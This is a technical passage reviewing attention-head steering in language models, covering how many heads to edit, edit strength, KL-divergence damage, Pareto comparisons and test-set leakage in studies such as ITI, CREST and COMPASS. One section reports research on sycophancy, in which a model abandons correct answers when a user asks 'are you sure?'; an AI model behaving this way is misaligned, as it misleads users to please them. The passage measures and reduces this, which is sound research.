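*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* reports the best results from editing about 38% of all heads in two DeepSeek-R1 models, which is about 128 of 336 heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 298 of 784 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's method, CREST, is meant to shorten the reasoning without losing accuracy.

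The sweep used the 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which the paper also reports results. Each problem accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the score.

| Model | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, CREST | Tokens, unedited | Tokens, CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17.8% | 20.0% | 17,034 | 13,388 |
| 7 billion | 44.4% | 44.4% | 13,709 | 9,488 |

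The smaller model solved only two more problems with the edit, and the larger one solved the same number. With so few problems, accuracy can't show whether the best share of heads is 38% or, say, 30% or 45%. The 21% and 31% drops in length are better evidence that the edit worked.

Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that the gain from LoFiT's trained offsets levelled off when they edited 10% to 20% of the heads. Zeng and colleagues edited half of all heads in work on conflicting instructions. The collapse rate rose about 17-fold when they edited a random half instead of their selected half, and about 15-fold when they edited every head.

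Li and colleagues also tried ITI without selecting heads. Editing all 1,024 heads gave a true\*informative score of 35.4% at best, compared with 42.3% for a selected set and 30.5% for the unedited model. That is only about two fifths of the selected set's gain. A poorly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the difference, because 35.4% is the best result without selection. More likely, many of the extra heads disturbed the model without making its answers more truthful.

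### The results side by side

The table lists the number of heads that each study found best or chose to use.

| Study and task | Edit | Ranking | Number and share of heads | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues: GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed offset | Attribution | 8 (0.8%), the most tested | Longer answers; other effects not compared by K |
| Stöhr and colleagues: spatial questions, three vision-language models | Amplified difference from the mean | Patching | 1, 7 and 12 (0.4% to 1.0%) | Average F1 on general questions changed by +0.1 to −1.9 points |
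| Pan and colleagues: image against text, Qwen3-VL-8B | Bias on attention scores | Patching | 20–30 (under 3%) | Not compared by K |
| Ortu and colleagues: image against common knowledge, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B | Rescaled attention weights | Preference for one of two words | 40 (3.9% and 5.2%) | Right word fell to 31st place on average in LLaVA-NeXT |
| Li and colleagues: TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B | Fixed offset | Probe accuracy | 48 (4.7%) | Higher perplexity; some loss of informativeness |
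| Yin and colleagues: LoFiT | Trained offset | Size of trained scaling factors | 10–20% | – |
| CREST: competition mathematics, two DeepSeek-R1 models | Direction removed, length restored | Probe accuracy | About 128 and 298 (38%) | No loss on code, science or planning tests in two larger models |
| Zeng and colleagues: conflicting instructions | Rescaled values | Selected heads | Half of all heads | Collapse rate of 0.02% |

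The best share ranges from 0.4% to 50%, so none of these numbers is a safe default for another edit.

### Why the best number differs

The quality of the ranking alone can greatly change how many heads are needed. In the removal tests on Ministral, removing 7 heads in ranked order had as much effect as removing about 208 in random order on the same questions. With a poor ranking, the useful heads are scattered among many others, and K has to be large to include them.

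CREST may need 38% of heads partly because it ranks them by probe accuracy, and a head can have an accurate probe without influencing the output. Ranking by patching or attribution might reach the same result with fewer heads. Running the same sweep with two rankings would test this. If one curve rises much faster at small K, that ranking is better, and the other needs a large K because of how it ranks heads rather than because of the model.

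Redundancy between heads matters as well. Suppose that an edit changes K heads in one layer, that each adds a vector of length $\alpha s$ to the residual stream, and that the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors is ρ. The squared length of the combined offset is then

$$\lVert b_K \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 s^2 K \left[ 1 + (K-1)\rho \right]$$

If the vectors are perpendicular (ρ = 0), doubling K doubles the squared length. If they all point the same way (ρ = 1), doubling K quadruples it, exactly as doubling α would. In a large set, even slight alignment adds noticeably to the length. With ρ = 0.1, going from 8 to 16 heads nearly triples the squared length.

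For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with this squared length, provided that later layers are about equally sensitive to the directions involved. The K-th head then adds divergence proportional to $1 + 2(K-1)\rho$. At ρ = 0.1, the 11th head adds three times as much as the first. Since a good ranking puts the most useful heads first, each new head tends to add less gain and more divergence, and at some point another head is no longer worth adding.

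Calculating the similarities between the vectors takes little compute because they depend only on the directions, the values of σ and the output matrix. The formula is only approximate across layers, since each layer transforms what earlier ones have added.

How much harm an unnecessary head does depends on the kind of edit. A fixed offset such as ITI's shifts every selected head on every input, whether or not the shift helps. CREST only removes the component of a head's output along a given direction, so it hardly changes a head with almost no such component. The amplifying edit of Stöhr and colleagues likewise does little to a head whose output is close to its average. With LoFiT, training can give an unhelpful head a small offset. K can be larger with these three edits than with ITI because their effect on an unhelpful head can be close to zero.

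Finally, a sweep over K at fixed α favours the K that α was chosen for. This affects the sweeps by Dutta and colleagues and by Stöhr and colleagues, but not the one in CREST, which has no α to retune.

When the gain falls at large K, rerunning the largest set of heads at half the strength helps to show why. If most of the gain comes back, the combined edit was too strong. Otherwise, the added heads are probably unhelpful, as they seem to have been when Li and colleagues edited the whole model.

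### Do fewer heads mean fewer side effects?

Stöhr and colleagues prefer small sets partly because they expect that editing 70% or more of the heads would harm performance on other tasks. Some results support this. Editing the largest set of heads in Gemma caused its largest loss on general questions, and Zeng and colleagues' models collapsed more often when every head was edited than when only a selected half was.

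But the choice of heads can matter more than their number. In the models of Stöhr and colleagues, steering random heads changed accuracy and F1 on general image questions by an average of 0.1 points or less. Steering the same number of top-ranked heads lowered average F1 by up to 1.9 points on one benchmark. The heads that matter most for spatial answers apparently also matter for other questions about images. A better ranking can therefore increase side effects at a given K, because it finds heads with more influence on the output.

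Zeng and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. Editing the right half of the heads reduced the collapse rate, while editing a random half produced a slightly higher rate than editing every head. That last difference may be chance, but halving the number of heads clearly didn't halve the collapse rate.

Editing a large set of heads can also be fairly harmless when each change is small or well aimed. The CREST edit raised the scores of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 56.3% to 59.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 32.3% to 40.9% on GPQA-D, a test of graduate-level science. Both tests are outside the mathematics used to build the edit. But they still test reasoning, so a loss of quality in ordinary writing might not affect the scores.

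A study can also make editing a small set of heads look safer than it is by testing a weaker version of the edit. Ortu and colleagues report that accuracy on POPE, a test of identifying which objects are in a picture, stayed at 84% for Gemma and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT. For that test, they edited only the 20 heads that favour the picture and set their attention to the image to zero. The main edit changed 40 heads and both reversed and doubled the image's contribution, so the POPE result doesn't show that the main edit is harmless.

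Using fewer heads can increase side effects if the gain has to stay the same. Suppose two heads are equally useful and their vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Editing one head at α = 20 gives about the same gain as editing both at α = 10. If we measure side effects as the sum of the squared strengths, they are 400 for one head and 200 for two, so spreading the edit across both heads halves them.

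Editing a second head can reduce the damage even if that head is less effective than the first. If it provides a fraction $r$ of the first head's gain at the same strength, editing both does less damage for the same total gain when $(1+r)^2 > 2$, or when $r$ is above about 0.41. In the COMPASS sweep, the second head added 5.3 points to the first head's 10.1, a ratio of 0.52, so two heads might do less damage than one. The third and fourth added only 0.75 points each, far too little to justify the extra damage under these assumptions. However, accuracy was already above 80% by then, so those two heads may contribute more on harder problems.

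## Setting the number of heads and the strength together

Both settings affect the model through each layer's combined offset, so a strength that suits eight heads can be far too high for 100. Sweeping one setting while holding the other fixed can't show this.

### One vector per layer

For an ITI-style edit, the combined offset in layer $l$ is $b_l = \alpha \sum_h W_l^h \sigma_l^h \theta_l^h$, summed over the layer's edited heads. Li and colleagues published a copy of LLaMA 2 7B with these vectors stored as biases. A bias acts at every position, including the prompt, so it reproduces the original edit exactly only if that edit was also applied to the prompt.

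The stored version contains only one vector per layer, not K or α, so two settings that produce the same vectors are the same edit.

### Spreading an edit over more heads

The approximation below is a derivation, not a reported finding. It extends the argument for a single offset, in which the gain grows with α and the damage with α², to several heads. If head $h$ contributes a gain of $g_h$ per unit of strength, then for small edits

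$$\text{gain} \approx \alpha \sum_h g_h, \qquad \text{damage} \approx \alpha^2 \sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}$$

Here damage means KL divergence, and $C_{ii}$ is the damage from editing head $i$ alone at α = 1. For two different heads, $C_{ij}$ measures how much the effects of editing them overlap. It is positive if the two edits change the model's predictions in similar ways, zero if the changes are unrelated, and negative if they partly cancel.

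Suppose K heads each have gain $g$ and damage $c$. The total gain is $Kg\alpha$. The total damage is $cK\alpha^2$ if the heads' effects are independent and $cK^2\alpha^2$ if they are fully aligned. The table compares 10 heads at α = 15 with 50 heads at α = 3, with $g$ and $c$ set to 1. The middle damage column assumes that each pair of heads overlaps by 10%.

| Setting | Gain | Damage, independent | Damage, 10% overlap | Damage, aligned |
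|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads, α = 15 | 150 | 2,250 | 4,275 | 22,500 |
| 50 heads, α = 3 | 150 | 450 | 2,655 | 22,500 |

If the effects are independent, the 50-head edit achieves the same gain with a fifth of the damage. If they are aligned, every head has the same effect, so the number of heads edited does not change the damage for a given gain.

Even a small overlap limits what extra heads can save. If the average overlap is a fraction ρ of $c$, the damage at a fixed gain is proportional to

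$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

and more heads reduce only the second term. With 10% overlap, going from 10 heads to 50 cuts the damage by 38%, but adding every other head in the model could cut it by no more than another 15%.

The example also assumes that the 50th head is as useful as the first, which is unlikely if the ranking is any good. Suppose instead that the top 10 heads each have a gain of 1 and the other 40 have less. To reach a total gain of 150, α has to rise. With independent effects, the results are:

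| Gain of each of the other 40 heads | α needed with 50 heads | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,250 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2,813 |
| 0 | 15 | 11,250 |

Editing only the top 10 heads does 2,250 units of damage, so the larger set is better only if the extra heads have at least about 31% of the top heads' gain. A single head added to those 10 would need about 49%.

These figures assume that editing a weak head does as much damage as editing a strong one. That can't be true if the heads are fully aligned, because a head with less gain then adds a proportionally smaller change, and any two settings with equal gain do equal damage. Giving each head its own strength would also change the answer, since weak heads could then get weaker edits.

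Two results from Li and colleagues give a rough check on the assumption that all heads are equally damaging. They edited their selected heads at α = 20 and all 1,024 heads at α = 5. If the selected set was their usual 48 heads, Kα² is 19,200 for that set and 25,600 for the whole model, so under this assumption the whole-model edit should have caused a third more KL divergence. It caused less than a third as much, 0.08 compared with 0.27. Evidently the unselected heads disturb the model much less per unit of strength, or their offsets partly cancel. Kα² is therefore a reasonable guide for laying out a grid of settings to test, but the damage at each setting still has to be measured.

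### Grids for truthfulness and attention

Li and colleagues considered several scores when they chose K = 48 and α = 15 from their grid, rather than simply taking the cell with the highest score. They looked for the best balance between performance and "invasiveness" but gave no formula for it.

Neighbouring cells were probably hard to tell apart, since one validation question was worth 2.4 percentage points for each seed. In the later cross-validation, the standard deviation of ITI's score over five runs was 0.0495. If that is a fraction, as seems likely, it amounts to about 5 percentage points. (Read as a percentage, it would be less than half of one question.)

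*REAL* (2025), which proposes a different way to choose heads and adapts the strength, tests the two settings separately. With 48 heads fixed and strengths from 0 to 30, ITI got worse at the high end. At a strength of 20 it scored 26.09, compared with 42.84 for the new method. Yet 20 was the best strength for ITI in Li and colleagues' cross-validation. If both papers count strength in the same units, a pair of values that works well in one experiment can be too strong in another. Separate sweeps may also miss the best pair, because they only find the best α for 48 heads and the best K for one α.

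In a grid by Zhu and colleagues, the best strength clearly depended on the number of edited heads, K. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, as in their test of trained vectors, but here the program knew which document was relevant. In each edited head, it changed that document's share of the attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^\tau$. At τ = 0.1, the strongest of the settings that increased attention, a share of 20% becomes 85%. Applied to 20 heads, this setting gave the best result in the grid, with 91.6% of answers correct compared with about 59% for the unedited model. Applied to 600 of the model's 672 heads, it did worse than no edit at all, although weaker increases still helped. A sweep over τ with 20 heads would therefore wrongly suggest that stronger edits are better in general, and a sweep over K at τ = 0.1 would wrongly suggest that large sets are harmful in general.

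### A grid for sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) measured the gain and the side effects across a grid of head counts and strengths on Gemma-3-4B. The model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user expresses doubt ("are you sure?"), and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then replaces with wrong ones. The edit uses ITI's formula with the probe weights as the direction, and negative values of α push the model away from sycophancy.

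| Measure | Trend across the grid |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | Mostly stable, even with strong negative edits |
| Accuracy of second answers | Generally higher with stronger negative edits |
| Sycophancy rate | Lower with negative edits |
| KL divergence | Higher with stronger edits in either direction |

First-answer accuracy is a useful measure of the side effects of an edit against sycophancy, because the user hasn't yet objected and there is no sycophancy to correct. The KL divergence rises even though accuracy stays stable, so the edit is still changing the model.

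Genadi and colleagues then compared edited and unedited models, adding random directions as a control.

| Model | First answers correct | Second answers correct | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unedited | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
| Random direction | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Sycophancy direction | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unedited | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Random direction | 54.2% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
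| Sycophancy direction | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |

The edit raised second-answer accuracy by 11 points in Gemma and 12 in Llama, but for different reasons. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, Llama abandoned 44 of its 85 correct answers without the edit and only 21 of 84 with it, which accounts for its whole improvement. Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 without the edit and 31 of 90 with it. Most of its improvement came from correcting more of its wrong first answers when challenged, about 29 compared with 19 without the edit. This is welcome, but it isn't a reduction in sycophancy. Someone who chose K and α by second-answer accuracy alone would miss the difference.

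These counts also limit the grid's precision. With about 86 correct first answers, a sycophancy rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 3-point difference between neighbouring cells may be due to chance.

Genadi and colleagues also increased the number of edited places while keeping the strength fixed at α = −10. They edited the MLP outputs of whole layers in Llama-3.2-3B, not attention heads.

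| Layers edited | First answers correct | Second answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| 1 | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 41.5% | 36.0% |

They conclude that editing more layers generally reduces accuracy. But at a fixed α, editing four layers also makes the overall edit much stronger than editing one. If the layers' effects were independent and equal, four layers at α = −5 would do as much damage as one at −10, with twice the nominal gain. Without comparing those two settings, we can't tell whether four layers are too many or whether −10 is too strong for four.

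### Grids for political slant

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered three models towards more liberal or more conservative writing. They asked the models to write in the names of U.S. lawmakers and fitted probes to the head outputs to predict how liberal or conservative each lawmaker's voting record is. They then shifted the outputs of the heads whose probes predicted best along the probe weights while the models wrote about nine issues, such as immigration and gun control.

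The grid had six values of K, from 16 to 96, and seven of α, from −30 to 30. For each combination, three models each generated one text on each of nine issues, making 1,134 texts in all. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people.

Editing more heads steered the models more strongly. With 64 to 96 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama-2-7b-chat and just under 0.4 for Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. However, the averaged predictions of the top K probes matched the lawmakers' scores best with only 8 to 32 heads, depending on the model, and slightly less well with 96. Probe accuracy is therefore not a good guide to how many heads to edit.

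However, the stronger steering doesn't show that 96 heads are a better choice, because using more heads at the same α also makes the edit stronger. A fairer comparison would use settings with the same Kα, such as 48 heads at α = 20 and 96 heads at α = 10, which are both in the grid. If the heads were equally useful and independent, the 96-head edit would do half the damage. Kim and colleagues don't make this comparison, which would need a coherence score as well as a slant rating for each cell.

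They limited α to ±30 after a separate test in which GPT-4o judged whether the texts were coherent. Beyond that range, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent for each of the three models. A limit like this holds only for the number of heads used to find it. If damage grows with Kα², editing 16 heads at α = 73 does about as much damage as editing 96 at α = 30, so smaller sets of heads may have useful strengths beyond ±30.

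Editing some heads also seems to have had no effect on slant. In Llama-2-7b-chat with K = 96, editing heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.54 between α and slant, while editing heads from layer 22 onwards gave −0.02. Yet one of the model's ten best probes was on a head in layer 26. Such a head is the worst case in the derivation, because editing it can add damage without any gain. Leaving out the late layers might allow a smaller K with the same effect.

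*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports edits to far more heads, 256 of the 1,024 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, mainly at α = 25 and with ITI's difference of means as the direction. By the rough measure Kα², this edit is about 15 times as large as ITI's, which used 48 heads at α = 15. The model had to agree or disagree with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. In English, the edit moved the model's position in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt.

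Editing with the same directions, computed from English text, also shifted answers in four other languages, but it often produced many useless answers, meaning refusals and irrelevant replies. The table shows the average number of useless answers with 256 heads edited.

| Language and direction of edit | Unedited | α = 20 | α = 25 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, liberal | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
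| Slovenian, liberal | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Romanian, liberal | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| Romanian, conservative | 2.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 37.1 |
| Turkish, liberal | 0.6 | 19.8 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Turkish, conservative | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| French, conservative | 8.2 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 10.5 |

Testing only in English would suggest that all three strengths are safe. In Turkish, the liberal edit at α = 25 spoils more than half of the answers, while the conservative edit spoils almost none. In Romanian, the liberal edit is tolerable at α = 25 but not at 30. A grid should therefore include every language the edited model will handle, and both signs of α if users need both.

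The French figures fall as the edit gets stronger, but the answers don't necessarily improve. A model that chose the same option for every statement would give no useless answers by this count. Gurgurov and colleagues also plotted results for 512 heads but acknowledge exploring few settings. A fair test of the larger set would lower α from 25 to about 18 to keep Kα² the same.

### Comparing settings at equal damage

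The simplest way to compare different values of K fairly is to give each one the strength that causes the same KL divergence. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) does this for agents that choose routes through a simple simulated grid. For each type of edit, the method estimates how fast KL grows near zero strength, then sets the strength to reach the same target KL of 0.1. The measured KL on new situations stayed close to that target.

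The same approach works for attention heads. For each K, measure the KL divergence at a low strength $\alpha_0$ and call it $\mathrm{KL}_0$. The strength that should reach a target KL is

$$\alpha_K = \alpha_0 \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_0}}$$

Suppose editing 48 heads at α = 2 gives a KL of 0.004 and editing 96 gives 0.010. For a target KL of 0.1, the formula gives α = 10 for 48 heads and about 6.3 for 96. The square law may no longer hold at these strengths, so measuring KL again will show whether α needs adjusting to reach the target.

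The low-strength measurements also show how the heads' effects combine. If the heads are equally damaging, doubling K should double the KL when their effects are independent and quadruple it when they are aligned. In the example, the KL rises by a factor of 2.5, which suggests a small overlap, though heads with unequal effects could produce the same figure.

This grid has a row for each K and a column for each KL target, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Within a column, the damage is about the same, and any difference in gain comes from the choice of heads. Using the same values of α in every row is less efficient, because many of the edits will be too weak at small K and too strong at large K. If measuring KL first isn't practical, halving α whenever K quadruples is a reasonable substitute. Starting from 48 heads at α = 15, that gives 12 heads at α = 30 and 192 heads at α = 7.5.

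Controls also need their own strengths. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning on an artificial task, compares ranked heads with random ones and uses validation data to choose a separate strength for each type and number of heads. This is a stricter test than giving random heads a strength chosen for the ranked ones. On 512 test problems, the ranked heads had no consistent advantage. This may be because of the edits rather than the ranking. Reversing the sign of the edits didn't consistently improve or worsen the results, and if a direction has no reliable effect, no choice of heads will show an advantage.

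### Comparing at equal gain, and plotting the best settings

If the edit has to achieve a certain gain, such as 8 more points of truthfulness, it makes more sense to compare side effects at equal gain. This takes more compute than matching KL, since finding the right strength for each K means generating and scoring answers at several strengths.

Without a fixed target, one can plot every setting with its gain on one axis and its damage on the other. One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The unbeaten settings form the Pareto frontier, along which more gain always comes with more damage. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses such a plot to compare steering in two kinds of model. The new design reached a higher peak score for the intended concept, about 0.23 compared with 0.18, and lost fluency more slowly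 as the strength increased. Because the curves cover a range of strengths, the comparison doesn't depend on choosing one α for each model.

The table shows the results of the same test for six edits that Li and colleagues cross-validated on LLaMA-7B. Gain is the increase in the true\*informative score, in percentage points.

| Edit | α | Gain | KL | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, random direction | 20 | 0.7 | 0.02 | – |
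| Selected heads, CCS direction | 5 | 2.9 | 0.06 | Probe weights |
| Selected heads, probe weights | 15 | 4.3 | 0.06 | – |
| All heads | 5 | 4.9 | 0.08 | – |
| Selected heads, difference of means | 20 | 11.8 | 0.27 | – |
| Numbers scattered across heads | 15 | 8.7 | 1.95 | Difference of means |

Four of the six edits are on the frontier, meaning that no other tested setting is better on both counts. They include the random direction, whose gain is close to zero, so being on the frontier isn't enough to recommend an edit.

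The frontier also depends on which strengths were tested. Editing all heads stays on the frontier partly because the table has no weaker version of the difference-of-means edit to selected heads. If KL grows with α² and the gain with α, reducing that edit from α = 20 to about 11 would lower its KL to 0.08 and leave a gain of about 6.4 points. That would be more than the 4.9 points from editing all heads, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

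One can account for other side effects by discarding every setting that exceeds the limits on them before drawing the frontier. Settings only slightly worse than one on the frontier should stay in consideration until a larger sample makes the difference clear.

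## Choosing the settings without fitting them to the test questions

A sweep over K and α always produces a best setting, even if none of the settings has any effect, because scores vary by chance. Choosing the setting and reporting its score on the same questions makes the score too high. Using separate questions solves this problem, but an attention-head edit is fitted to data at several steps, and test questions can get into any of them.

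| Fitted part | What determines it | How test questions get in |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and σ | Head outputs on labelled examples | The averages include answers to test questions |
| Head ranking | Probe accuracy, attribution or patching scores | Someone ranks the heads first and splits the data afterwards |
| K and α | Scores from a sweep | The sweep runs on the test questions |
| Layers | A sweep, or how well activations separate | As for K and α |
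| Prompts | Trial and error | Someone rewords a prompt after seeing test results |
| Judge and quality limits | A sample of graded answers | Someone moves a limit so that a favoured setting passes |

A direction can fit the examples used to compute it much better than new ones, because a head's output has so many dimensions. Suppose a head with 128 independent dimensions carries no information about the label, and someone averages its outputs over 100 examples from each class. By chance alone, the two averages will differ by about √(2 × 128 / 100) = 1.6 standard deviations. Assigning each example to the nearer average would classify about 79% of those same 200 examples correctly, but only about 50% of new ones.

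K and α are only two numbers, so they can't store individual answers in this way. Information about the test questions leaks in through picking the settings with the best of many noisy scores.

### How much selection inflates a score

Suppose that all 1,024 heads of a model are uninformative, and each head's probe guesses the labels of 200 validation answers, half of them true. A single probe's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,024 independent normal values lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best probe scores about

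$$50\% + 3.25 \times 3.5\% \approx 61\%$$

The top 48 probes would average about 57% accuracy, although none of them predicts better than chance. Heads in a real model share inputs, so their errors are correlated and the best score is lower. If the 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best probe would reach about 59%. Unbalanced labels can raise the scores. TruthfulQA averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that labels every answer false is right about 56% of the time.

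ITI's best probe reached 83.3% accuracy, far more than chance could produce, but the order of the 48th and 49th heads could easily be due to chance. To find the best accuracy expected by chance for a particular model and dataset, one can shuffle the labels, refit all the probes and record the highest accuracy. This accounts for the correlations between heads.

The same reasoning applies to a grid of K and α. If all $m$ settings are equally good, with true accuracy $p$, the best one's score on $n$ questions exceeds $p$ by about

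$$E_m \sqrt{1-r}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $E_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ independent standard normal values (1.7 for 15 settings, 2.0 for 30 and 2.5 for 110) and $r$ is the correlation between the results of different settings. The correlation matters because every setting answers the same questions. The table assumes 30 settings that all score 40%, the same as the unedited model.

| Validation questions | Apparent gain, independent results | Apparent gain, r = 0.8 |
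|---|---|---|
| 41 | 15.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

With r = 0.8, any two settings disagree on about one answer in ten, which seems plausible for neighbouring cells. Even then, the best of 30 useless edits tested on 41 questions would appear to offer a gain of 7 points. The inflation shrinks if one setting is clearly better than the rest, because its lead is then real. Adding questions helps more than trimming the grid, since using four times as many questions halves the inflation, while going from 110 settings to 30 cuts it by only a fifth.

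### What Inference-Time Intervention held out

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 using 81 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. For most of their results, they used two-fold cross-validation, which kept test questions from being used to select the heads or find the directions. But they don't mention removing the 81 questions from the folds, which would otherwise cover the whole dataset, so those questions were probably also used for testing.

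That overlap can't explain much of the result. If selection had inflated the score on those 81 questions by 7 points, the score on all 817 would have risen by only 0.7 points, whereas ITI's gain on Alpaca was 32.6 points.

It is less clear how they chose α = 20, the strength they used when comparing directions. They searched for each direction's best strength "in the same way" as in the original sweep, which had given 15. The two values may differ only because they weighed several scores when choosing 15. But if they chose 20 using the cross-validated scores, the 42.3% they report for that setting is the best of several test scores. By the formula above, picking the best of seven strengths on 817 questions would inflate the score by about one point, compared with a gain of 11.8 points.

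The random 4:1 split they describe is another weakness of their probes. It divides question-and-answer pairs, and each question has about seven answers, so for almost every validation answer, the training set contains another answer to the same question, often in similar words. A probe can score well by recognising the wording. For the cross-validated results, they split the development half 4:1 again, without stating whether they divided it by question or by pair. This leak stays inside the development half, so it doesn't inflate the final score, but it could make the ranking worse by favouring heads that respond to wording over heads that respond to truth.

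Even a clean split by question leaves very similar questions on both sides. TruthfulQA has 38 categories, and its superstitions category includes questions about what happens if you smash a mirror, walk under a ladder, see a single magpie or step on a crack in the pavement. The reference answer is nearly always that nothing in particular happens. The weather category includes questions about where it never stops raining, where it never stops snowing and where it rains all the time. An edit fitted to some of these questions has already been fitted to questions much like the others. Li and colleagues found improvements across most categories, so no single group of questions explains the gain. But each category could appear in both halves, and only holding out entire categories would show whether the edit works on unfamiliar kinds of misconception.

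### CREST and its two mathematics benchmarks

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* fixes CREST's share of edited heads at about 38% for every task, rather than tuning it for each one, partly to avoid leakage from the test set. But the sweep that produced this figure used the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, which are also in the main results, so the fixed share avoids leakage for the other tasks but not for those problems.

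CREST's calibration data may also overlap with its test questions. The paper says it finds its heads and vectors using 500 training examples from MATH-500, but that benchmark has only 500 problems, all taken from the test set of a larger collection called MATH. Either the calibration used the entire benchmark, on which the paper also reports results, or the examples came from MATH's training set and the description is imprecise. The first would be a real overlap, though a mild one, because calibration never uses the correct answers.

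Several tests played no part in either step, and they offer a way to check for overfitting. The table shows the reduction in tokens.

| Test | Role | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–24 | Chose the share of heads | 21% | 31% |
| MATH-500 | Possibly calibration | 25% | 34% |
| AIME 2025 | None | 31% | 33% |
| AMC 2023 | None | 38% | 33% |

If the share of heads were overfitted to AIME 2022–24, reasoning should shorten most on those questions, but it shortens least. The shorter reasoning is therefore credible despite the overlap.

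The accuracy figures are less reliable. For the smaller model on AIME 2025, one table shows a rise from 20.0% to 30.0%, and another shows a rise from 17.0% to 20.3%. The test has 30 problems, so the two gains differ by only two problems. The model's answers are also sampled, so repeated runs can give different scores. Anyone reproducing the method would also need to check the number of heads in the code, because the description of the method keeps the top 10% while the experiments use 38%.

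### COMPASS: settings frozen before the test

Dutta and colleagues kept three separate sets of problems for each benchmark. For GSM8K and MATH, they computed directions and head scores on 1,600 problems, half of which the model had answered correctly. They used another 300 to choose the layers and α, with K fixed at 8. Then they ran the model on the test problems once. They also compared the text of the MATH problems used for Qwen3-4B with MATH-500 to confirm that no problem was in both.

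Their search covered four or five strengths for each of several groups of layers, perhaps 20 to 30 settings in all. According to the table above, the winning score on 300 problems could be two or three points too high. The reported score doesn't have this bias because it comes from problems that weren't used to choose the setting.

The researchers chose α separately for each benchmark, so the settings might not work on others. To test this, they applied the heads, directions and α from GSM8K, unchanged, to GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K's test problems to cause models to make mistakes. They also applied the MATH settings unchanged to HARP, which has 4,780 problems from American mathematics competitions.

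| Model | Benchmark used for tuning | Gain on its test set | New benchmark | Unedited | Frozen edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 16.9 | GSM-Plus | 60.4% | 71.1% | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 13.6 | GSM-Plus | 65.6% | 80.4% | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 2.8 | HARP | 21.5% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 22.6 | HARP | 35.4% | 49.1% | 13.7 |

(The gains on the original benchmarks use the unedited scores from the main comparison, which are slightly higher than those in the sweep over heads.)

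With the frozen edit, Qwen kept its whole gain on GSM-Plus. In the other three cases, about 40% to 65% of the original gain remained. Overfitting is only one possible reason for the loss, since HARP is also much harder than MATH-500. Llama solved about 57 more HARP problems with the edit, and its answers became twice as long.

This is the strongest evidence so far that settings for a head edit can carry over to new questions, but the new questions closely resemble the old ones. GSM-Plus consists of reworked GSM8K problems. MATH and HARP both draw on American competitions, and Dutta and colleagues report no check for problems that appear in both datasets. The results also don't show that an α chosen for arithmetic would suit a different goal, such as truthfulness.

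### How many validation questions are enough

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested how small a search for settings can be. Their method, AUSteer, scales individual numbers within head outputs or MLP activations instead of shifting whole heads. As in head editing, the two settings are how many numbers to scale (up to 100) and how strongly to scale them. When compute is limited, they recommend sweeping the settings on only 50 to 100 examples.

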